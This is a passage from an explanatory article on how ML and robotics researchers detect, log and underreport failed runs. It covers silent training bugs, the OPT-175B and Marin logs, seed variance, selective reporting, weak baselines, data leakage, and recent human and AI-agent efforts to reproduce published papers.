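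A demonstration video also doesn't show how long it will take to make the robot reliable. A robot that puts away 100 cups a day with a 99.9% success rate drops about one every ten days. At a 10% success rate, it would drop 90 a day. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, estimates that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a lab demo to reach 99.9%, and another ten for each additional nine (99.99%, and so on). Brooks co-founded iRobot and has sold robots for decades, so he has seen this process more often than most. But his estimate is a rule of thumb, and better learning methods could shorten the time needed. He also co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots, which gives him a commercial reason to doubt humanoids.

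## How do machine learning researchers notice and log failed runs?

Anyone in the room can see a robot drop a cup, but a failed training run may leave no such obvious sign. A student might start training the robot's policy in the evening and find a finished model and a chart in the morning. If a bug has cut the policy's success rate from 80% to 70%, the files look just like those from a good run.

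Other failures are easy to notice. A run crashes when a machine breaks or the program hits an error it can't handle. It diverges when the loss, the number that training should reduce, rises sharply and stays high. Crashes are routine on large computers. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), prepared for a course at Argonne National Laboratory in August 2026, set aside about 60 of 90 minutes for how to keep a run going until it finishes.

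### Silent bugs

With a silent bug, the program keeps running but produces a model that works less well than it should or only seems to work well.

The loss may not reveal such a bug. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next token. Its loss is usually

loss = average of −ln(probability it gave to the token that came next)

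An untrained model that assigns equal probability to each of 50,000 tokens has a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. An initial loss far above that suggests a bug. But halfway through training a new kind of model, nobody knows what the loss should be, so a researcher may think 2.6 is fine when a run without the bug would have reached 2.5.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford, has described two of its own silent bugs in unusual detail. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" that shares its experiments and training logs as well as its finished models. One of those models has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training. Towards the end of its training, the team ran a "cooldown", making smaller and smaller changes to the model and giving it better data.

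After the first cooldown, which the team named Bison, Marin did well on most tests, but it scored about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The team eventually found GSM8K's test questions in its own training data. This usually raises a score, but here it seems to have lowered it, because the model had learned the questions without the special tags that the standard test puts around each calculation. Its results looked much more reasonable with a differently formatted prompt.

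The team had already changed its code to leave out the file of test questions, but the run used an older copy of the data that the computer cluster had stored. Anyone who checked only the code would have thought the problem was solved.

The researchers were lucky that the formats differed, because a raised score would have given them less reason to investigate.

The second bug was in the program that shuffled the training data. It chose the example for each position *x* in the training order with this formula:

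p(x) = (a·x + b) mod N

*N* is the number of examples, and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. If *a* and *N* have no common factor, every example comes up exactly once, so a simple check for missing or repeated data will pass. But suppose *N* is 1,000, *a* is 3 and *b* is 0. The program reads examples 0, 3, 6, ..., 999, then 2, 5, 8, ..., 998, then 1, 4, 7, ..., 997, going through the file three times. If the first half of the file is web pages and the second half is mathematics, on each pass the model gets about 167 web pages in a row, then about 167 pieces of mathematics.

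The training loss jumped to a new level near step 190,000 and stayed there, although nobody had changed the mix of data. The loss on validation text did not change. If the model had become unstable, both losses should have changed, so the team suspected the order of the data.

A second cooldown, Mantis, used a better shuffle and different mathematics data. The jump disappeared, and scores rose from 54.7% to 69.1% on GSM8K and from 29.3% to 42.7% on HumanEval, a programming test. The team changed the shuffle and the data together, and added more Python code partway through, so these scores don't show how much harm each bug had done.

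### Which checks catch which bugs?

Researchers have several cheap checks, and each one misses something:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the loss | Divergence, or a sudden jump | A bug that was there from the start |
| Train on a handful of examples until the model knows them by heart | A model that can't learn at all, perhaps because part of it never changes | Wrong labels, which a model can also memorise |
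| Reproduce a known baseline | A score lower than other people get with the same method | A mistake that the original also contains |
| Train again with another seed | A difference that was only luck | A bug that affects every seed |
| Look at the outputs | Faults that the score doesn't measure | Rare faults |

A falling loss can be a sign of a problem, as Meta's researchers found while preparing to train OPT-175B, a language model they released in 2022. According to a Stanford seminar on the project, an early version of the data contained extra escape characters (symbols such as backslashes), and the model lowered its loss by learning to predict them. For example, if the loss were 2.5 on ordinary tokens and 0.1 on escape characters, and one token in twenty were an escape character, the average would be 0.95 × 2.5 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 2.38. The average loss would be about 5% lower than without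 the escape characters, even though the model was no better at predicting ordinary text.

The researcher also chooses what the loss measures. *The Objective Function* (Moss, 2021) is mainly about how machine learning researchers establish the authority of their systems. Moss spent nearly two years with people who build these systems, at a research lab in New York, two data science bootcamps and several conferences. At a planning meeting, a senior researcher told his colleagues that "your objective function is subjective". The objective function is the formula that training minimizes or maximizes, and the team could choose any one it liked. If the team chooses a poor one, every chart can look good while the model learns the wrong thing.

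Testing a method on very little data saves time because one that fails this test is unlikely to work on more data. Irpan, a machine learning researcher, overheard a student tell a professor that the student's elegant method didn't work on even one image, after the professor joked that it might start working on a million.

Researchers also have to look at what the model produces. For *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl (2025) spent a month in a leading academic computer vision lab in North America, interviewed its researchers and followed its work online for a year. In one discussion, a researcher noticed that a model which reconstructs moving scenes had turned one building into two, an error that might barely have changed a score averaged over the whole picture. The group then considered whether the data or the model's design had caused the error.

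In another case from the same lab, a researcher showed an animation of a body moving in an S-shape, and a colleague asked whether the shape came from the training data or whether the model had learned to generate it. The researcher had in fact written the movement by hand. Without asking, the colleague might have misread the output and credited the model with the movement.

### Trial and error

Researchers who suspect a fault often change something and retrain the model instead of forming a theory about the cause and testing it.

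Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 people who built machine learning systems for companies and public organisations. They gave each one the same scenario, in which an intern had left behind a model that recognises rooms, such as kitchens and bedrooms, for blind people. The participants had to decide whether the model was ready to use and, if not, what should be fixed.

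The researchers had planted problems in the scenario. The intern had collected the training pictures from the web, so they were bright and professional, whereas users would take ordinary photos at home. Some objects also appeared in only one type of room. Televisions, for instance, were in every living room and nowhere else, so the model could learn to recognise a television instead of a living room.

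Most participants started with the mistakes they could see in the test results. Only two suggested that users' photos might differ from the training pictures, for example in brightness. About three quarters of the participants with moderate or long experience of computer vision discussed searching for hidden faults only after the interviewer brought it up.

Only three of the 18 participants described testing a suspected cause directly. One would cover parts of a picture to see whether the model was relying on the colour white to recognise kitchens. The other 15 mostly planned to try a fix and see whether the results improved. One experienced participant described trying out different model designs as something they do "dumbly at the beginning".

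This approach can make sense when training takes little compute, since the developer wants a better score. But it can hide the cause of a failure. If she adds more pictures of kitchens and accuracy rises, she may never learn whether the model had been relying on the walls or simply needed more data. Her log will list the changes and scores but not what each change was meant to test, because she may not have had a theory.

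The participants described what they would do with an imaginary model, so their everyday habits may be better or worse. The interviews were about deciding whether a model is ready for use, and Balayn and colleagues did not ask how many runs people abandon or how they record those runs.

### What an automatic log leaves out

A machine learning lab can record far more than a robotics lab, because its experiments run entirely on computers. Most of the record comes from an experiment tracker, a program that saves each run's settings and draws charts of its progress. In the lab that Engdahl visited, the tracker listed every run by name, plotted measures such as loss and accuracy, and estimated which settings had affected the results most. Labs also keep configuration files, which list the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. If a run diverges, the researchers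 can go back to an earlier checkpoint and try again.

None of this necessarily explains why a run ended. Suppose the student's tracker contains this entry:

| Run | Steps | Final loss | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup-touch-v3-fix2 | 41,200 of 100,000 | 0.083 | Stopped by user |

A researcher may stop a run because the loss looks bad, or because she has found a bug, had a better idea, or given up the machines to a colleague with a deadline. Her reason may be in a chat message that nobody will connect with the run a year later, or she may never have written it down.

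A reader also can't calculate a failure rate by counting the log's entries. A run that crashed and restarted six times may appear as one entry or seven. If a student tries 200 settings to find a good one, the log contains 199 runs she didn't use, even though her search succeeded.

Marin keeps explanations of its runs outside its tracker. The tracker lists runs under nicknames such as "original-ocelot" and "groovy-parrot", and many entries link to a discussion page "for narrative", where someone has to write the explanation.

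Researchers also share what they learn from failed runs as tricks, which are part of the collective knowledge that Li and colleagues describe. In Engdahl's lab, people called a useful fix a "trick" if they approved of it and a "hack" if they did not. One trick for reconstructing a large scene was to lower the learning rate, which sets how much the model changes at each step. This trick came from a note accompanying some code, not from a paper.

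Engdahl describes how researchers in the lab notice problems, but doesn't count the failed runs or trace any of them from the tracker to a paper. We therefore can't tell from this account how many problems the researchers forget.

### The OPT-175B logbook

In a 2016 blog post, Irpan wrote that researchers normally publish "a few good settings, and none of the settings that failed". Meta departed from this practice in 2022 by releasing a log of the training of OPT-175B, a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. The log is 114 pages long, according to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, and records the work of the engineers who took turns keeping the run going. Meta AI said in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that the company wanted other researchers to be able to build on its work more easily. This was apparently the first such log released by the team behind a large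 language model, according to Teague's unofficial workshop notes, *Has It Trained Yet?* (2022).

The project had five engineers, about 1,000 graphics processors and three months. The engineers calculated that they needed 33 days of uninterrupted training. In his notes on a talk by Susan Zhang, who worked on the model, Teague counts about ten false starts in the first month. The team often changed a setting and then changed it back. It had no formal process for experiments and made most decisions by debate.

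Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that hardware failures caused at least 35 manual restarts over two months of the main run. Each time, the engineers paused training, ran tests to find the faulty machines, removed them and continued from the last checkpoint. The team also estimated that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. They had replaced over 100 machines, so they subtracted the 35 manual restarts and assumed that the rest were automatic. The true number could be lower if the engineers sometimes replaced several machines at once.

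Lockwood estimates how much of the time the run made progress:

uptime = days of training needed at full speed / days that passed

The run completed about 33 days of work over 56 to 63 days, so its uptime was between 52% and 59%. The total length is a range because descriptions of when the run began and ended differ. The calculation doesn't separate time when the machines were broken from time spent on training steps the team later threw away.

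The loss also diverged repeatedly. The engineers could usually rescue the run by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. They chose checkpoints from before warning signs appeared, such as a sharp rise in the numbers produced by the model's last layer.

The fuller record can change how a reader interprets a reported failure. In the paper, the team reports trying to replace AdamW, its method for updating the model, with the simpler stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Progress soon stalled, so the team went back to AdamW. From the paper alone, a reader could easily conclude that SGD doesn't work for models of this size.

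The Stanford seminar gave more detail. In runs 12.35 to 12.40, the engineers tried to imitate SGD by changing AdamW's settings. They later discovered that one change had never taken effect, so the results of all six runs were worthless. Run 12.41 used real SGD, but a bug disabled another component they had wanted to include, and the learning rate was probably too low. The paper's sentence is accurate, but the team had hardly tested SGD. In the terms used for the robot and the cup, the test failed, but someone who read only the paper would think the idea had failed.

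BigScience, an open research collaboration that trained its own large language model, kept a file called *Lessons learned*. One entry describes a run in which the researchers halved the learning rate. This helped at first, but the loss spiked at step 11,500 and took about 2,000 steps to recover, so they put the run on hold and tried other approaches. The entry explains why they stopped, which a tracker's "stopped by user" label does not. A run like this can be hard to classify, because the loss recovered but the researchers still set the run aside.

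### Marin's failed experiments

Marin tries to record failures while the work is still going on. According to Marin, its discussion pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, cover all of its experiments, and its published record "includes failed experiments". Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) likewise states that every experimental detour in the training of the 32-billion-parameter model is public. (Google supplied the computers.)

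There were plenty of detours. The loss spiked more often than it had in the team's smaller model, and people who followed the run online disagreed about whether it was failing. Some thought it was doomed, while others found the spikes acceptable because the loss came back down each time. By step 80,000 it was clear that the pessimists had been right about this version of the model. The team's retrospective lists what it tried:

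| Change | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a tighter limit on the gradient, which determines how the model changes | Step 56,400 | The spikes continued |
| Limited unusually large updates to the model | About step 72,200 | The spikes continued, though perhaps less severely |
| Skipped unusually large updates | Before step 80,000 | The spikes continued |
| Rebuilt the record of past updates and restarted | From step 80,000 | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
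| Switched to Muon, a different method for updating the model | From step 80,000 | The loss spiked later, then kept rising |
| Added QK-Norm, which keeps certain numbers inside the model from growing too large | From step 80,000 | The spikes stopped |

Marin's retrospective also reports that the team accidentally turned off the limit on large updates for several thousand steps, which may have made the spikes worse. The team had considered QK-Norm at the start but left it out because an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter trial had both been stable without it, a decision the retrospective attributes to "hubris".

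These details help another lab in a way that the finished model can't. If a team's loss starts to spike, it can see that three kinds of limit didn't solve the problem in a similar run and try QK-Norm sooner. One run doesn't prove that every large model needs QK-Norm, and Marin notes that Meta's Llama 3 team seems to have trained much larger models without it.

The retrospective also describes training that the final model's published total of 6.437 trillion tokens leaves out. The total excludes the Bison cooldown, which used another 1.074 trillion tokens, about a sixth of that total, and the short restarts at step 80,000. Someone who used the published total to estimate the cost of developing such a model would underestimate it.

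The record is less complete for smaller experiments. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* includes several disappointing results. In three experiments, the team added specially formatted text from Wikipedia, arXiv and Stack Exchange to a cooldown, and each time recorded "No major improvement compared to control". The team judged a method for choosing training settings "not worth it" compared with its own rule of thumb. One entry about filtering data ends with a note that it seems like a loose end.

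Many entries in Marin's list of experiments have no conclusion. A program compiles the list and a person then edits it, so it doesn't show what share of the experiments failed. To find that share, a reader would have to go through the discussion pages one by one and decide how to treat each experiment that nobody had written up.

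## What has the reproducibility literature found in machine learning?

Few labs publish records of failed experiments like Marin's, so most evidence about unreported failures comes from people who checked finished papers. Some retrained the same model many times to measure how much its score varied by chance. Others tested a field's claims against stronger baselines, read the code behind the papers, or tried to reproduce the published results. Much of the best-known work dates from before 2025, and later studies have changed some of the conclusions.

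### Five seeds

Luck matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The program's own attempts produce its training data, so a few unlucky early ones can leave it stuck with a poor strategy.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages looked like results from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant on a standard test (p = 0.0016). The paper shows only one of the 126 possible splits, so the experiment demonstrates that such a gap can happen but doesn't establish that it is common.

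Most papers of that period used too few runs to reveal the problem. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer. The main reason was computing time. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that five runs on each of about 50 Atari video games took more than 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

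Agarwal and colleagues measured how unreliable results from a handful of runs are. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small random samples from the 100 runs, treating each sample as the results of a separate paper. The median score across games, then the field's usual headline number, varied so much between samples that a researcher would need 50 to 100 runs to estimate it reliably, not the 20 or 30 that people in the field thought were enough. In one case, the published ranking of two algorithms was probably in the wrong order.

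Using only a few runs can also bias the median. For the SPR algorithm, the expected median differed by 0.03 points between 5 runs and 100, on a scale where an average human scores 1. SPR's average lead over another algorithm was only 0.08 points. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean instead, which averages the middle half of all the scores and needs fewer runs to give a stable estimate.

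These studies are now five to nine years old, but the variation they describe persists. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two widely used algorithms, PPO and SAC, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed. A lab that trained five seeds on that task would have a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of seeing no failures. Roughly one in six such labs could therefore honestly report five successful runs out of five and still mislead readers about how often PPO fails.

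Even with 100 runs, a poor summary can hide the failures. Suppose 70 runs score 800 and 30 score 0. The average is 560 and the standard deviation is about 367, so a chart showing one standard deviation either side of the average covers 193 to 927 and leaves out the failed runs. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest showing the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which here would be 0 to 800.

Results varied much less between runs in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. In the supervised tests, the middle 90% of runs never spanned more than 5% of the possible range. A missing seed count therefore matters more in a paper about a walking robot than in one about sorting photographs.

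Physical robots add variation that a random seed can't control. In *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms on Real-World Robots* (2019), Lynnerup and colleagues attribute poor reproducibility to differences between training runs, randomness in the robot's surroundings, and settings that papers may not report. They recommend a standard evaluation procedure with proper statistics. Friction in a joint or the light in the room can change between runs, so a lab can't repeat a run exactly even if it has the original code. Robotics papers also tend to report few trials, as described earlier, which makes it even harder to tell whether a poor result came from the training run or from the conditions during the test.

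### The best of ten

So far nobody has chosen which runs to report. Suppose two methods are identical, and each averages 80 points with a standard deviation of 2 between seeds. If the scores follow a bell curve, the expected score of the best run is

expected best of n = 80 + 2 × e(n)

where e(n) is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve. For ten draws it is 1.54.

| Seeds tried | Expected best score |
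|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 |
| 5 | 82.3 |
| 10 | 83.1 |
| 20 | 83.7 |
| 100 | 85.0 |

If two methods perform equally well and their scores vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, a paper that reports the best of ten seeds for its own method and the average for the baseline will typically show a lead of about 3 points. That lead would look convincing, because the difference between two ten-seed averages would have a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

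Tanaka and Mahmood found that most of their results did not follow a bell curve, so exact numbers calculated by assuming one would differ in practice. When each run either succeeds or fails, reporting only the best run hides failures in the same way as showing only the best take of a video. With a 30% failure rate, the best of ten independent runs is a failure only if all ten fail, which has a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million.

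Henderson and colleagues wrote that selecting the top few runs from a larger number was "not uncommon", and cited two papers that had done it. In their Atari study, Agarwal and colleagues also found that the published scores of two algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, came from a related procedure, similar to taking a maximum. When they evaluated an older method, DER, by CURL's procedure, it scored far higher than CURL's published result, which suggests that DER was probably the better method.

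*Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who pick seeds can run into the multiple comparisons problem without realising it. The arithmetic is the same as for the twenty worthless ideas in the first section, except that all the attempts test the same idea.

Reporting the best run can be reasonable when someone plans to train ten models and use only the best, since they want to know how good that one will be. But the baseline should get ten attempts too, and the lab should test the best model again on fresh trials, because part of its high score may have been luck in the test.

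### Weak baselines

A lab can also make its new method look better by comparing it with a weak baseline, often unintentionally. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of the same algorithm, TRPO, on the simulated runner. With matching network sizes, the implementations averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points. A new method that scored 1,000 would lose to the first and beat the other two, and a paper could describe any of these comparisons as "our method against TRPO".

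McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, checked how often this happens in one field. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air, water and other fluids move. Standard programs solve these equations step by step on a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many researchers have trained models to approximate the answer faster.

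The review found 82 articles, published up to April 2023, that compared the speed or cost of such a model with a standard program. In 76 of them (93%), the researchers reported that machine learning won. McGreivy and Hakim then asked whether each of the 76 comparisons met two conditions:

- Both methods had the same accuracy, or took the same time. Otherwise a rough answer from the model competes with a precise answer from the standard program, which could also have been fast if someone had given it a coarser grid.
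- The standard program was an efficient one for that problem.

Sixty of the 76 (79%) failed at least one condition. Larger claimed speed-ups were more likely to come from a weak baseline.

McGreivy and Hakim ran stronger baselines for ten articles, and in seven the standard program outperformed the machine learning model. One model reported as "12 times faster" was between 35 and 500 times slower. Another model's advantage shrank from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 7. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field.

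The two reviewers know the standard methods well, which helped them find good baselines but may also have made them stricter. However, they passed an article whenever they were unsure. They also blame a lack of expertise more than bad faith, since even specialists struggle to predict which standard program will be fastest on a given equation.

### Where are the negative results?

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for unpublished failures. In a random sample of articles from the wider field, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results.

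The argument is indirect because published studies can't show how many others went unpublished. If fair comparisons often favour the standard program, as the ten re-runs suggest, then researchers must often be building models that lose to it, yet only four of the 82 articles reported a loss. Some of the other losing models are probably in abandoned projects, which would be publication bias. Others were published as successes because they were compared with a weak baseline.

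For outcome reporting bias, McGreivy and Hakim had a cleverer test. One popular type of model, the physics-informed neural network or PINN, is known to be slower than standard programs at this kind of problem. They took a random sample of 60 PINN articles and compared them with the 76 winners:

| | Articles claiming a win | PINN articles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 76 | 60 |
| Compare speed in the abstract | 61 (80%) | 5 (8%) |
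| Compare speed anywhere | 76 (100%) | 7 (12%) |

McGreivy and Hakim conclude that researchers advertise speed when they win and keep quiet when they lose.

That is probably true, but the table exaggerates it. Articles had to compare speed to enter the first group, but not to enter the PINN group. Of the seven PINN articles that did compare speed, five (71%) did so in the abstract, close to the 80% in the first group. The evidence for selective reporting is therefore the 53 PINN articles with no speed comparison. Some of those researchers may have left out an embarrassing result. Others may have cared about something else, such as whether the method works at all, and seen no point in timing a method that everyone knew was slow.

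Other innocent reasons help explain the shortage of negative results, but they don't easily explain why none of the 232 abstracts was purely negative. The review's own rules excluded PINNs from the 82 articles, which partly accounts for the 93%. Researchers also choose problems where they expect to succeed, and an abstract naturally describes what a new method is good for. McGreivy and Hakim say they have evidence of reporting bias but not proof, and they warn that their findings may not hold outside fluid mechanics.

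Some articles showed more direct signs of selective reporting. A few reported speed for some equations but not others, and three compared the model with a strong baseline in the main text but a weaker one in the abstract. Readers can verify these cases from the articles alone.

### Small studies with high scores

Publication bias can show up in the statistics when many labs study the same question. Among studies that use machine learning to diagnose Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia from brain scans, the larger ones report lower accuracy, even though a model trained on more data should do at least as well.

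Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, explain this with a simple model. The accuracy a lab measures with *n* patients is

measured accuracy = A + αnᵝ + overfitting + luck

*A* is the accuracy a lab could reach with unlimited data. The second term is negative and shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, because more data help. Overfitting here means that the lab has adjusted its model to fit the test patients too closely. Both overfitting and luck shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The lab publishes only if the measured accuracy exceeds a threshold.

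Here is what happens with one of their sets of made-up values, if every lab publishes only results above 80%:

| Patients | True average accuracy | Average measured accuracy | Average published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72% | 78% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 81% |

Published accuracy falls as the number of patients grows, even though true accuracy rises. This can happen without any lab misreporting its results, because results vary more among small studies, so more of them far exceed the accuracy needed for publication.

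Saidi and colleagues then reversed the calculation to estimate *A* from published results. For schizophrenia they estimated 73% (range 70% to 81%), and a later study of 1,100 people reported 80%. For Alzheimer's disease they estimated 88%, and a study with a sample of 85,721 reported 91%, also within the range. The method did badly on autism, where it gave 87% (80% to 93%) but a study of about 1,000 people reached only 75%. Small studies may also recruit patients who are more alike and so easier to classify, which the model does not allow for.

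### Leakage

Some of the overfitting in that formula comes from data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into a model's training. Marin's maths questions were an example, although in that case the leak lowered the score.

Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed reproducibility problems in machine learning across the sciences in 2023. McGreivy and Hakim summarise their evidence as 22 articles from 17 fields, covering such problems in 294 papers. The evidence shows how widespread these problems are but not how frequently they occur, since it comes from papers that somebody had already examined for errors.

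Saidi and colleagues simulated a common form of leakage. Twenty imaginary teams each chose the most useful measurements using all their data, and only then set aside 30% of it for testing. The test data therefore influenced which measurements each model used, even though no team trained its model on that data.

Using all the data to choose a measurement, and only then splitting the data into training and test sets, can make noise look predictive. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no measurements of 100 people, half of them ill, and the measurements are pure noise. Each measurement agrees with the diagnosis for about 50 people, with a standard deviation of 5, so the best of the 1,000 will agree for about 66 by luck alone. The researcher picks that measurement, randomly puts 70 people in the training set and 30 in the test set, and checks how well it predicts illness in the 30. On average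 it will be right for 66% of them, because they are a random portion of the same 100 people, but it will be right for only half of new patients.

If she had split the data first and picked the best measurement from the 70 alone, the test would have shown 50%. The two programs contain the same steps in a different order. Rerunning the first program would give 66% again, so someone would have to read the code, or collect data from new patients, to find the error.

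AI agents can now read the code that most reviewers didn't have time to read. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues randomly chose 100 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and had an agent compare the 87 that came with code against that code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, a median of 7 per paper, and rated 388 of them medium or high severity. Eleven researchers checked 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% wrong and another 8.3% trivial.

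Most of the discrepancies were missing code or code that didn't do what the paper described. Others were bugs and serious errors of method. The agent found the code behind every result it traced in only 8 of the 100 papers. When the released code is incomplete, readers can't check for data leakage, though the results may still be correct.

### People who tried to reproduce papers

In a study published in 2019, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using the original code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. He chose the papers and counted the successes himself. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites a smaller 2022 attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers, which succeeded with only 25% of them despite using their published code and data.

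*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) estimates that the share of empirical AI papers that were reproducible rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The researchers recorded what each paper shared and applied success rates from an earlier study, without rerunning the papers. The earlier study had reproduced 6 of 7 papers with open code and data (86%) and 5 of 15 with open data only (33%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 42% to nearly 100% for the first rate and about 12% to 62% for the second. The increase in sharing is well supported, but the 64% estimate depends on success rates from 22 papers.

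People still reproduce machine learning papers by hand. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers for an official track at NeurIPS this December. But most of the new reproducibility figures come from AI agents.

### AI agents that try to reproduce papers

An agent can fail to reproduce a paper because the paper is wrong or because the agent is not good enough, so the success rates below depend on both the paper's correctness and the agent's ability.

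Early tests mostly showed the limits of AI agents at reproducing research. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the best agent in early 2025 scored 21% on PaperBench, a test in which agents must reproduce machine learning papers from scratch. On a subset of the papers, it scored 27%, while human researchers scored 41%.

In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and grouped them by what their authors had released. They picked one result from each paper in advance and gave four agents one attempt each at reproducing it.

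| Released with the paper | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 14 (41%) |
| Code and data | 33 | 9 (27%) |
| No code | 33 | 5 (15%) |

The three groups are the same size in the benchmark but not at the conference. Salunkhe and colleagues placed 33% of the papers they classified in the first group, 44% in the second and 13% in the third. If its results are weighted by those shares, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, would reproduce about 30% of the papers that anyone could attempt.

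The agents caused much of the shortfall. Salunkhe and colleagues had verified that everything needed was available for the first group of papers, yet every agent failed on most of them. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most of the agents stopped early. In 63 of the 400 runs, the main error was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. None of the four was the best model available at the time, and stronger models would probably do better. Agents have come close to perfect scores on CORE-Bench, an older test in which they only rerun code that is known to work.

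Full reproduction remains difficult for stronger agents too. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier setups on 93 tasks from 12 research areas, some outside machine learning. The best setup earned 59% of the available credit but completed only 14% of the tasks in full.

Two large projects tried the papers from ICML 2026, another leading conference. In one, 1,221 volunteers used coding agents for 19 days. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports these results for 2,226 papers:

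- 51% had at least one claim that an automated judge accepted as verified.
- 266 papers (12%) reproduced fully.
- 23% had at least one claim that somebody had falsified or contested.
- For 242 papers, different teams reached conflicting results.

The attempts varied a lot in quality. *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge*, one participant's entry, tests whether a language model solves more of ten problems when it gets several tries, and uses this as a stand-in for the claims of most ICML papers on language models. Such a test provides little evidence about any particular paper. The organisers expected some unevenness, and *Reproducing ICML 2026* promises that people will check the prize winners' logbooks.

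In the other project, SAI, a company that reviews research, tried to reproduce all 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, fewer than 1% of submissions. Two Chinese technology outlets agree that SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in 8, but they calculate percentages from different totals. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026) uses the 105 completed reproductions, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, uses the 92 papers with at least five claims to check. This makes little difference to the share of papers above 80%, which is either 8% or 9%. A bigger problem is that 程 describes the other 58 of the 92 papers as impossible to reproduce, although SAI's agents may have confirmed up to 40% of the claims in each.

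### What a failed reproduction shows

It is often unfair to conclude from a failed reproduction that the original lab hid something, as *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) shows. Before the STAI-X conference published its papers, an agent tried to reproduce 133 tables and figures from 36 of them. Authors had already filled in a form explaining what their code could and could not reproduce.

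The agent's check was unsuccessful for 85 of the 133 results. For 68 of those 85, the audit found no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, the data might be private, or the full experiment might take too long to run. Three of the 48 results that the agent checked successfully still needed a correction or an explanation. The conference raised 20 issues and eventually closed them all, though in some cases nobody had fully reproduced the result.

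Reproductions can also be wrong. Dong and colleagues describe a case from the ICML challenge in which the organisers had to withdraw a finding that a paper was incorrect, because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

Several of the problems in this section can make a reproduction fail, and only some involve a failure that the lab knew about:

| Why the second attempt failed | Did the first lab hide a failure? |
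|---|---|
| Code, data or a required model is no longer available | Nobody can tell |
| The second team or its agent made a mistake | No |
| The seeds were different | Not if the first lab reported all its runs |
| The original had a bug or a leak | Not unless the lab knew |
| The original was the best of many runs, presented as typical | Yes |

Four of the ICML papers that SAI tried to reproduce belong in the first row because they depended on models that have since gone offline, though their results may still be sound.

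More often than people expect, a result can seem not to reproduce just because the labs used different random seeds. Suppose a method averages 80 points across seeds with a standard deviation of 2, and two honest labs each report the average of five seeds. The difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 2 × √(2/5), or about 1.3 points, so there is a 21% chance that the second lab's score will be at least a point lower than the first's. If the first lab had reported 80 and claimed a one-point improvement over a baseline at 79, the second lab would then seem to find no improvement.

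A successful reproduction doesn't rule out hidden failures either. A student could train ten models, publish only the one that scored 83, and release its code, data and seed. Anyone who ran the code on the same kind of machine would probably get 83 too, but they wouldn't see the other nine runs in her experiment tracker.

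## Why do failures go unreported, and which remedies work?

Researchers can leave failures out of a paper without meaning to deceive anyone. Their reasons matter because most remedies deal with only one or two of them. For example, a journal for negative results won't help a student who never has time to write up her own.

### Why researchers leave failures out

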